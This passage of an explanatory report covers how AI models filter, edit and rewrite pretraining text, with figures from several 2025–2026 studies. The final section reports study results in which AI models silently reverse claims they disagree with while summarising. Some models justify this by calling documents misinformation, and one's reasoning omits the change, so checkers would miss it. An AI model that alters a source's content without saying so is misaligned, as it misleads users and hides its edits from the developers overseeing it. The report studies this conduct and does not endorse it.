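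That best detector was trained to recognise words that another model had substituted, so it saw plausible replacements as well as obvious ones. According to Brooks and colleagues, it sometimes favours the harder reading, while detectors guided by probability propose the easier one. They also tried two general-purpose models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did little better than chance. GPT-3.5 gave one correct word the worst possible score and justified the score with an incorrect grammatical explanation. Those models are years out of date, but a newer one could make the same kind of mistake and give a more persuasive explanation for it.

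### Unusual examples and wrong labels

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with labeled datasets, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", because some of the labels are wrong. To find the wrong labels, they train a model on the data and look for items whose labels don't fit its predictions.

The share of flagged items that actually have wrong labels varies widely between datasets. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) switched 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images, so they knew which ones were wrong. Their detector flags an image when its features fit the other label more than twice as well. With one type of network, 96% of the flagged blood-cell images had wrong labels, but only 32% of the flagged retinal images and 29% of the flagged breast images did.

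Two popular methods flag possible label errors in different ways. *Confident learning* splits the data into parts and predicts each part's labels with a model trained on the others. It flags an item if the model's probability for a label other than the recorded one exceeds that label's threshold. *Dataset cartography* trains one model on all the data and, after each pass, measures the probability the model gives to each item's recorded label. Items whose labels the model still hasn't learned after many passes are suspected errors.

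In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) applied both methods to three Russian datasets, removed the flagged examples and retrained. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give rare labels as much weight as common ones.

| Task and number of training items | Nothing removed | Confident learning | Dataset cartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123) | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9260 |
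| Acceptability of sentences (8,524) | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6438 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (2,337) | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.6441 |

Removal lowered the score in five of the six cases. The exception was confident learning on the smallest and noisiest dataset, where it removed 35% of the items. The test set there had only about 290 items, so the gain may be luck. Removing the same number of items at random gave a worse result than the methods did in five of the six comparisons. The methods therefore found items that were worse than average for training, but most of those items were still useful.

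In the sentence dataset, 1,289 of the 1,567 items that confident learning removed were labelled "unacceptable", the rarer label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias against rarer labels in a benchmark of 19 datasets. A model that has seen few examples of a category tends to be underconfident about it, and the detector treats that low confidence as a sign of bad labels. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the messages ranked least trustworthy were all labelled "spam", and several of them really were spam.

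Calibrating the model largely removed the bias. Calibration means adjusting the model's confidence so that, for example, statements it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A few dozen checked examples were enough to help. Calibration would also help a corpus editor whose priors are a hundred times too low for a whole subject, but it can't separate individual truths from errors. If a perfectly calibrated editor gives a million statements a prior of one in a thousand, about a thousand of them are true, and the editor can't tell which ones from the prior alone.

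In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) tried to separate unusual apps from mislabelled ones in a set of 870,514 Android apps. They wanted to predict which apps Google would remove for breaking its rules, but their labels recorded only whether an app had disappeared from Google's store, not why. An app that its developer had withdrawn therefore counted as mislabelled. One detector flagged apps with unusual features, another flagged apps whose closest neighbours had the opposite label, and a third flagged apps whose label differed from a classifier's prediction.

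Removing the flagged apps never improved the predictions. The researchers then trained models on flagged apps alone and tested them on ordinary ones. The models trained on unusual apps scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, so most of those labels were probably correct. A model trained on apps that all three detectors had flagged scored 0.25, far worse than guessing, which is consistent with swapped labels.

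The low score does not establish that the labels were wrong. Those apps were chosen partly because their labels contradicted a classifier, so a model trained on them would learn a reversed pattern even if every label was a genuine exception. The unusual apps are better evidence, because the detector that flagged them compared each app only with others that had the same label. They suggest that rarity and error are different properties, and that a rarity score mostly finds rare examples, whether or not they are errors.

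### A sentence from after the cutoff

A model's training data stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Developers train a successor partly to include what has happened since, so the editing model's knowledge ends before the newest documents it handles. Its priors are out of date for those documents, and it may be unable to tell how far.

Suppose an editor trained before October 2026 reads the sentence "the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false". The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that exponential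 growth is unavoidable. Specifically, there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>.

The editor's training text would include many papers that derive results from the hypothesis, and probably some bad attempts to settle it, so a low prior for the sentence would have been reasonable. But the sentence is true. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm that beats the supposed limit. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for any fixed *c*. Anthropic released its own proof, and two researchers soon posted simpler ones.

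In one night earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). An editor with a September cutoff would have learned that all 372 were open, and might "correct" any page that listed them as solved.

Experts who follow the news daily had trouble keeping up. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft that calls two related conjectures widely believed. He said the draft was dated, "but that's the point." On 25 October he had written about a new method that multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps. He expected that either someone would beat it or, after a long time without improvement, he would gradually come to believe nobody could. Five weeks later, in Computational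 Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he reported that OpenAI had proved the exponent 2.25 optimal, a possibility that had never occurred to him.

A careful editor can still accept the sentence about the hypothesis, because OpenAI published a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Suppose that, before considering the proof, the sentence has a prior probability of one in a million, and that people would assert it one time in a thousand if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives it a probability of about 0.1%. If a true refutation is 100,000 times more likely than a false one to come with a formal proof that passes the check, the probability rises to about 99%.

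The editor has to run the check itself, because a web page saying "There is a Lean proof" doesn't verify the proof. It also has to make sure that the formal statement means what the English sentence says, since a computer can check a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Stefan Szeider made this comparison for the OpenAI proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to hold. An editor that accepted the refutation and added that 3-SAT was now easy in practice would have introduced an error.

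People can check a proof too, but more slowly. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he reads a new result by "assuming the proof is wrong until I'm convinced otherwise". He starts with a low prior but is willing to look at the evidence. He admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking of its refutation, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo called the first version he received completely unreadable, and the team had to produce a clearer one before publication.

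Counting the pages that report a result is a poor substitute for this work. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, blogged about the refutation because his students had just told him about it. His post shows that an expert took the news seriously, but it isn't a second proof. A page can also reach an expected conclusion through a bad argument. Most specialists believe that P is not equal to NP, and in 2025 a computer science journal published a supposed proof of this. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) replied that the proof relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. An editor guided by its priors might have kept this flawed proof and deleted the sound but surprising refutation.

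Most surprising truths have no equivalent of a Lean proof. If one laboratory reports an odd measurement and then closes, or a single sailor says where the sun stood, the editor has only the testimony and its own estimates of *P*(*o*) and *e*. Outside evidence may turn up later, as it did for the sun, but it helps only if the testimony is still there to compare it with.

### When deletion still pays

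Even so, most improbable statements on the web are false. Suppose an editor flags 10,000 of them and 200 are true. Deleting them all removes 9,800 falsehoods and 200 truths from the successor's training corpus. This helps the successor unless losing one truth does more harm than keeping 49 falsehoods.

Let *q* be the share of flagged statements that are true, and suppose losing one truth does as much harm as leaving *L* falsehoods in the corpus. Deleting the flagged statements does less harm than keeping them when *q* is less than 1/(1 + *L*).

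| Harm from losing one truth, in surviving falsehoods | Deletion pays if the true share is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% |

By this test, automatically changing the suspect words in Psellus would have been a bad idea. The specialist could judge 763 of them, and 72% of those were correct. Even if every real error were replaced perfectly, the changes would do more good than harm only if spoiling a correct word did less than two fifths as much harm as leaving a wrong one.

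In other cases deletion works well. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that missing a wrong label often does more damage than discarding a correct one, especially in large datasets where many items contain the same information. They switched a tenth of the labels in a set of chest X-rays, cleaned the set with their detector and retrained the network. Its test errors fell by 33.8%. Standard confident learning, which flagged fewer images, reduced errors by 6.2%.

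This is good evidence for aggressive cleaning when the errors are random and the data are repetitive. If a detector discards one correctly labelled X-ray of pneumonia, hundreds of others show much the same thing. If it discards a measurement that one laboratory reported once, no other record can replace it, so *L* is much higher.

Deleting material can even improve a model when the material is correct. Developers make models more helpful by training them on pairs of answers, with a label marking the better one. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs that were hardest for models. This didn't help, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. Yet leaving out the hardest pairs improved the trained models' win rates on a standard benchmark by 9 to 16%. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best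 share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to 81% for one with 14 billion.

The benchmark measured the quality of the models' replies, so losing a fact about an obscure compound would hardly affect the results. A filter chosen because it works well for a small model may also discard material that a larger successor could have learned from.

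To find out whether deletion is worthwhile, the developer could check a random sample of a few hundred flagged statements against outside evidence, which would give a fair estimate of *q*. Checking all ten million by hand would take a million hours, or about 500 working years, at the pace of the Psellus specialist. The editor's own estimate can't replace the sample, because it depends on the same priors that made the statements look improbable. In the worked example at the start, the two editors would have put *q* at 91% and 9% for the same kind of statement. The editor with the outdated prior would have concluded that deletion was worthwhile even if each lost truth did nearly ten times the harm of a surviving falsehood.

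## How current pipelines filter, edit and rewrite training text

In September 2015 Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, saved a page called "5 Facts About Gallipoli". Its five bullet points describe the Allied attack on a Turkish peninsula in the First World War. One lists deaths by nationality for five nationalities, including 43,000 British and 8,700 Australians. A heading for advertisements and some stray code from a comment box surround the list.

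A developer considering this page for training must decide whether to keep it and whether to tidy it. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) prints eight versions of it rewritten by different methods, so we can follow the page most of the way through a modern pipeline.

### Scoring the page

The first steps use software without AI to apply fixed rules and remove duplicates. DCLM-RefinedWeb, the collection Yu and Xiong worked from, had been through only these steps. Duplicates waste training time, but deleting them also removes evidence of what a text said. If the software treats near-identical pages as duplicates, it keeps only one of two copies of Herodotus that differ in one word, and which wording survives is a matter of luck.

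Next, a classifier scores each page. Yu and Xiong used DCLM-fastText, which bases its score on words and short runs of words. They kept pages that scored above about 0.018, which came to a tenth of the text.

Yu and Xiong trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a random tenth of the web text and on the tenth that the classifier scored highest. They averaged the results of 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. The average rose from 0.250 with random text to 0.286 with selected text. On the five tests of world knowledge, it rose from 0.236 to 0.287. When they kept a fifth of the text instead of a tenth, the overall average fell to 0.271.

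Other classifiers learn from a larger model's ratings, because running the larger model on every page would cost too much. The standard example is FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's web collection. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated a sample of web pages for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict the ratings. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses FineWeb-Edu because even its largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, also describes a small classifier that learned from annotations by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

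These classifiers can remove a surprising truth in different ways. DCLM-fastText encodes no information about Africa or the sun, so it would remove the sailors' report only by discarding the whole page for some other reason, such as its style. A large model that rates pages does encode such information, and it may lower a page's score for a claim that seems inconsistent with it. Even if the model classifies the claim as true, it may give the page a low score because one laboratory's odd measurement has little educational value for most readers.

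### Which pages score badly

On one page in Yu and Xiong's collection, a job candidate correctly answers an interview question about binary numbers, beginning with "i THINK". A classifier scored the page higher than only 4.8% of the collection. After a rewriting model put the same answer into tidy sentences, the page scored higher than 97.9%. The answer was no more correct, so the change in presentation raised the score. The rewriter also deleted "i THINK", so the successor would train on a confident answer instead of a tentative one.

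Yu and Xiong also trained a rewriter to maximise its output's DCLM-fastText score, and it learned to write in an academic tone. It rewrote the Gallipoli page to say that the text "provides a detailed account of the casualties" but left out every figure. A filter that can score such prose highly will tend to favour people who write formally over knowledgeable people who write quickly.

An older kind of filter uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* words of a page the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the perplexity is

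exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*)

The filter discards pages whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity averages over all the words on a page, so one surprising word makes little difference. If a surprising truth makes one word 500 times less likely than the expected word would have been, the perplexity of a 100-word page rises by about 6%, and that of a 1,000-word page by about 0.6%. Unusual spelling that makes every tenth word 20 times less likely raises perplexity by about 35%, however long the page is.

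Perplexity filters therefore penalize unfamiliar ways of writing much more than unfamiliar facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on text that models handle badly. For example, models often fail at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English. This evidence concerns models' answers, not filters, but a model that handles a dialect badly probably also predicts it badly. If so, a perplexity filter is more likely to remove a true statement when it is written in that dialect.

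Filters can also discard good text because of what surrounds it. Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 study in which Dodge and colleagues found that words developers want to exclude often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that keeps or drops whole documents removes the harmless text too.

More recently, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched discarded pages for facts. The researchers started with the same web text as Yu and Xiong but used only the part that DCLM-fastText scored low. A language model looked for pairs of pages that disagreed about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The researchers kept a disagreement only if authoritative sources elsewhere supported both versions and human reviewers approved it. This left 1,094 questions from 8,254 candidates.

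The two dates can't both be right, so a version can have a good source and still be wrong. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, which may explain the second date. But the exercise shows that the low-scoring pages contain a good deal of checkable information, including evidence that sources disagree.

Most of this information still reaches models by other routes. Pan and colleagues asked 32 models the questions without letting them look anything up. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions for 52% of the questions and failed completely on only 2%. Models were more likely to give both versions when more pages supported the less common one.

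The low failure rate is less reassuring than it looks because the test included only facts that an authoritative source elsewhere supported. It therefore excluded the facts that a filter is most likely to destroy, which are those recorded only on the page it discards.

### Editing with commands

A filter can only keep or discard the Gallipoli page. To remove the advertising heading and keep the list, a developer needs an editor.

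In ProX, as Yu and Xiong describe it, a small model with 0.3 billion parameters writes short programs to edit the whole collection of training text. It learned from example programs that Llama 3 wrote for a sample of the text. The programs use a fixed set of operations, such as deleting a passage or normalising it to a more standard form.

This limits the damage the editor can do, since it can't add, for example, a paragraph about Winston Churchill. But it might mistake a row of figures and nationalities for clutter and delete it. Normalising can also introduce errors like the one that changed Elizabeth Gaskell's "lion" to "loin".

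### Writing the page again

Other methods replace the page with new text, partly because developers are running out of good pages. Rewriting can lose surprising truths, but it can also preserve them, because a clumsy page that contains one might fail the filter at first and pass after a model has tidied it.

In WRAP, a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrases each page in the style of Wikipedia. Its version of the Gallipoli page keeps all the death figures but adds that the campaign has become a symbol of bravery and sacrifice.

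ReWire gives far more freedom to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The prompt presents the page as a draft by an AI assistant, with instructions to work out the draft's purpose and write a better version. The new version should use details from the draft "whenever they are useful" and should not be shorter. The prompt has no instruction to add only what the draft supports.

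The rewriter turned the five facts about Gallipoli into an essay. The essay keeps the death figures and adds the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, several battles and Churchill's resignation, none of which appear on the original page. It also says that Mustafa Kemal led the Ottoman forces. Their commander was a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, and Kemal, who later founded the Turkish republic, commanded a division. The original page didn't mention a commander. The rewriter added the name that most readers would expect, and a successor trained on the essay would learn the error as a fact from the web.

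Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines web pages with text that models write from them, such as questions and answers. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, lists 1.9 trillion tokens of this synthetic text and says that Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, wrote it. KORMo's developers used about a trillion of those tokens and only 280 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC's ordinary web text.

### How RePro rewards faithfulness

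Yu and Xiong thought that a prompt alone wouldn't keep a rewriter close to its source. For their own method, RePro, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. They started with small models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each of 41,000 training pages, the model wrote eight versions, and the training made versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a version is

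*r* = 3(*D*<sub>new</sub> − *D*<sub>old</sub>) + *S* + *F* + *L*

*D* is a quality score from 1 to 5, which a model called DataMan gives to the new and old texts. The other three terms are 1 if the version passes a check and 0 if it fails:

- *S* checks meaning. Another model compares the words of the two texts in context and produces a similarity score, called BERTScore, which must be at least 0.65.
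- *F* checks that the format is the same, so that a list remains a list.
- *L* checks that the new text is at most 1.25 times as long as the old one.

A rewriter trained without these checks turned the Gallipoli list into a long essay that dates the start of the operation to 19 May 1915, more than three weeks after the landings that ANZAC Day commemorates. In tests with a 400-million-parameter successor, the average score was 0.217 with the faithfulness rewards and 0.195 without them. Even a developer who cares only about test scores therefore has a reason to want faithful rewriting.

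But the formula doesn't protect individual statements. Suppose a page has a quality score of 3. One rewrite keeps an odd sentence and scores 4, while another drops the sentence, reads more smoothly and scores 5. If both pass all three checks, their rewards are 6 and 9, so training favours the version without the sentence. The length check doesn't prevent this because it sets only a maximum. The meaning check covers the whole text, so changing the sun's position from "right" to "left" would probably barely affect the result.

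Yu and Xiong compared the methods by training successor models of three sizes. They trained each successor on the highest-scoring original pages. For the last four rows of the table, they also included an equal amount of edited or rewritten text.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| With WRAP | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
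| With ProX | 0.196 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
| With ReWire | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| With RePro (1-billion-parameter rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |

RePro's gain over the original pages was 14.5% for the smallest successor but only 3.7% for the largest. Training the largest successor for longer raised its gain to 4.7%. All these successors are tiny by current standards, so it's hard to say how much RePro would help a model of the size companies now release.

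The originals in this mixture give only limited protection against editing errors, because they are the pages that scored well to begin with. With the 4-billion-parameter rewriter, 63.5% of the rewritten text that Yu and Xiong selected came from pages that had failed the filter. For those pages, the successor trains only on the rewritten version.

RePro is much more faithful to the original text than WRAP and ReWire. In a sample of 30,000 pages, its rewrites supported 95% of the original's key points and omitted up to 92% fewer of them than the other two methods did. But RePro makes two small changes to the content of the Gallipoli page, although Yu and Xiong say that it "strictly adheres" to it. It adds that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which isn't in the original. It also replaces "deaths" with "casualties", a change that would be missed by a check that the number was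 preserved. Military casualties usually include the wounded, so a successor could learn that 8,700 Australians were killed or wounded, when the original figure counts only deaths.

Faithfulness and measured benefit conflict on the tests of world knowledge. The 1.4-billion-parameter successor scored 0.312 on these tests with ReWire's text and 0.298 with RePro's, although RePro did better overall. Yu and Xiong attribute ReWire's advantage to knowledge that its large rewriter adds from memory. They found a similar pattern with question-and-answer text in the style of Nemotron-CC. A developer who judges a rewriter by such tests may therefore reward it for adding well-known facts, and the tests are unlikely to detect the loss of obscure ones.

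The computing time needed for rewriting pushes developers towards small editors. Rewriting 72 billion tokens took about 63,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips with ReWire and 727 with the smaller RePro model, including RePro's training. At the same rates, 10 trillion tokens would take 8.8 million hours with ReWire and about 97,000 with RePro.

Small models also recall fewer facts. On the questions that Pan and colleagues took from discarded pages, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters failed completely 81% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the version with 397 billion. A model that can't recall a fact won't necessarily reject it when it appears on a page. But an editor that has never learned a fact can judge it only by what usually happens, so a small editor will probably treat more truths as surprising than the successor would have.

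### What developers say they do

Companies have described using one model to prepare training text for the next. The clearest account is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. To get some of them, it used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to transcribe a large number of PDF-like documents. An earlier language model, Qwen2.5, then "refined" the transcriptions, which yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its specialised versions for mathematics and code wrote trillions more, including textbooks and questions with answers.

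The refining step closely resembles the work of a scribe's corrector. Digitisation introduces errors, as it did with Psellus, so the transcription needed correcting. But Qwen2.5 handles only text, so it had to work without the original page and had no way to check whether a strange word was a transcription error or what the author wrote. The report says that refining improved the quality of the text but doesn't say how often it changed the meaning.

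Qwen3's developers also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject, safety and other qualities. They then used small trial models to find which mixture of individual documents worked best.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes using an unnamed language model to rephrase factual texts in different styles and from different perspectives. The model rewrote long documents in short pieces, with the earlier pieces as context, to avoid losing information. An automatic check then compared the meaning of each new passage with its source.

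The developers had a good reason to do this. Models learn little from reading a fact once, and repeating the same text has diminishing returns. Moonshot tested three ways of training an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text and measured the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten times | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version, ten times | 27.39% |
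| Ten rephrased versions, once each | 28.94% |

Rewriting therefore made the model better at recalling facts, probably because a fact is easier to learn when it appears in several wordings, provided that the rewriter keeps it. The table doesn't show whether the rewriter kept the unusual facts, because losing a few of them would hardly affect the total. Moonshot lists factual accuracy and hallucination (made-up statements) among the unsolved problems of using the method on other kinds of text. It rephrased each of its large collections at most twice.

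By 2026 developers could train models on text that others had already edited. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from August, says that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion tokens came from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, including newer versions of Nemotron-CC. Motif's developers would have had no part in Nvidia's earlier choices about those pages.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different prompts, rewriters and source texts, then used the combination with the highest average score on tests of factual knowledge, reading and reasoning to produce a collection of 486 billion tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), from the team behind RePro, updates the rewriter whenever the successor stops improving, so that the new text suits what the successor still has to learn. The prompt for a checking model in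 *DataOrchestra* (2026) includes a rule that the editor must not alter the meaning of the original, so developers do recognise this danger.

Outsiders can't easily tell how common these practices are. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 models from 17 families, found that developers who describe their corpus preparation in more detail don't necessarily disclose more about where the text came from. Even if a developer names every filter, readers may be unable to find the pages those filters were applied to.

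### Removing a subject on purpose

Developers sometimes filter training data to limit what a model learns. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to let anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the model). To make the model less useful to criminals, the company removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions.

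The filtering may not have been applied to the original pretraining corpus. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model builds on the earlier Kimi K3 and differs from it mainly in its later training. The effect was also modest. InternetUA reports that, according to Moonshot, the filtered model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor.

Still, Moonshot knew what it had removed, and it could test for the loss by comparing the two versions on hacking tasks. A developer whose editor removes surprising truths wouldn't know what was missing or how to test for it. The truths have no common subject, and the editor has either classified them as errors or left them out without classifying them. The developer could train a second successor on the unedited text, but wouldn't know which questions to ask the two models.

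Rathi and Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving related subjects such as biology intact. A classifier marked the medical words in FineWeb-Edu, and the training procedure either ignored those words or replaced them with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then did little better than guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a much weaker effect, leaving the model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary one trained with a 30th of the computing power.

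The effect grew with the size of the model, so developers can't count on a larger successor to work out what a filter has removed. But models can learn a surprising amount from the text a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A fact that many pages mention in passing may likewise survive a filter that removes the main articles about it.

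## What models do with statements they do not believe

When an editor model rewrites a page that contains a statement it thinks is false, it can copy the statement, add a doubt, leave it out, or replace it with what it expected to find. Two research groups measured this in 2026. One found that all the models it tested were less faithful to claims they disagreed with, in some cases much less. The other found almost no difference.

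### Documents that differ in one claim

For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents average 264 words and read like official announcements that a large study has confirmed some claim. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. In one pair, for example, one document says that babies should sleep on their backs and the other says that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers asked models to summarise each document in one sentence. They tested 22 versions of models from eight families, including some saved partway through training.

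A good summary of the second document says that a study recommended stomach sleeping, because that is what the document says. It may add a separate note that the advice is dangerous. The researchers measured each model's *FaithGap*:

FaithGap = *F*<sub>agree</sub> − *F*<sub>disagree</sub>

*F* is the percentage of summaries that are faithful, measured separately on documents whose claims were chosen to match what models believe and on documents with the opposite claims. A model that scores 99% on the first set and 67% on the second has a gap of 32 points. A model that is equally bad at both has no gap, so the gap isolates the effect of disagreement.

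Another model sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples below summarize a document reporting that the Sun orbits the Earth. The last column shows whether a successor trained on the summary would still see the claim.

| Type of summary | Example | Counts as faithful | Claim still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful with a separate note | The same, followed by "Note: this contradicts astronomy." | Yes | Yes |
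| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No | Yes |
| Editorial label | A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No | Yes |
| Added correction | A study confirmed this, but in fact the Earth orbits the Sun. | No | Yes |
| Reframing | A satirical article describes the Sun orbiting the Earth. | No | Yes, as fiction |
| Refusal | The model declines to summarise. | No | No |
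| Silent reversal | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No | No |

For a corpus, silent reversal is much worse than the other kinds of failure. If the editor hedges a claim or adds a correction, the successor still learns what the study reported. If the editor refuses, a developer can detect the refusal and keep the original page. After a silent reversal, the successor learns that the study found the opposite, and the text contains no sign of the change. The FaithGap counts all six kinds of failure equally, so it overstates how often an editor would destroy a claim.

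All 22 versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a small model trained without safety examples to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every version summarised at least 94% of the agreeable documents faithfully, so they could all do the task.

Most of the gap appeared during preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the gap before and after this stage.

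| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 |
| Tulu-3, 8 billion | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 |

Larger models usually had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points for the one with 70 billion. But size alone isn't enough to produce a larger gap, since the larger Tulu-3 model had a smaller gap than the smaller one until preference training.

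Preference training also changed how models failed. On documents with dangerous health advice, pseudoscience or stereotypes, the larger Tulu-3 silently reversed 6.2% of the claims before the training and 46.9% after. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Zahraei and colleagues think this happened because the training pairs treated passing on a harmful claim as much worse than summarising badly. If so, the training would have favoured a model that turned the claim into a harmless one.

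### Harmful claims, plain facts and open questions

The average gap was 30.7 points for the safety-related documents and 16.8 for neutral facts and mathematics. It was about zero (−0.4) for contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is proper science. Models seem to override a source only when they have a firm belief. This fits the earlier Bayesian account, in which an editor without a strong prior has little reason to correct anything.

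The neutral documents are the most relevant to surprising truths such as odd laboratory measurements, which are rarely offensive. On the false neutral documents, GPT-4o was faithful 83.9% of the time and silently reversed the claim 6.5% of the time. The larger Tulu-3 model reversed the claim 10.9% of the time after preference training. Claude Sonnet was less faithful than either, but it mostly added corrections, which left the original claim readable.

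Safety training doesn't explain the gap on neutral documents. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, with and without safety examples. After preference training, the version without them was 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents but slightly less faithful on neutral ones. The researchers attribute the failures on neutral documents to the model's own knowledge, so a developer couldn't prevent them by choosing an editor with no safety training.

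### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Asking models to extract each study's conclusion "exactly as it is stated in the document" helped some of them. Most of the open-weight models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

An explicit instruction to report only the document's content, without adding knowledge or judgement, often worked better. It raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on the disagreeable documents from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%. Claude Sonnet improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%, though on mathematics it went from 64.3% to 91.3%. Four of the 15 models tested got worse. One, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had often reported stereotypes faithfully and added a separate note. The instruction ruled out notes, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points.

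An editor that only tidies wording can follow this instruction, but one that is supposed to correct errors can't, because correcting an error requires judging whether the claim is true.

Asking models to reason before they summarised made several of them less faithful. The gap for the larger Llama 3.1 rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet usually described the document as misinformation, satire or a test, and used this to justify not reporting the claim. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning most often covered the document's structure or style without mentioning that it was changing the claim. A developer checking this reasoning for bad edits would have missed these failures.

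The researchers repeated the preference training of the smaller Tulu-3 with pairs that marked the faithful summary of a disagreeable document as the better answer, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In a larger Gemma 3 model, they also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished disagreeable documents from agreeable ones. Adjusting it raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%.

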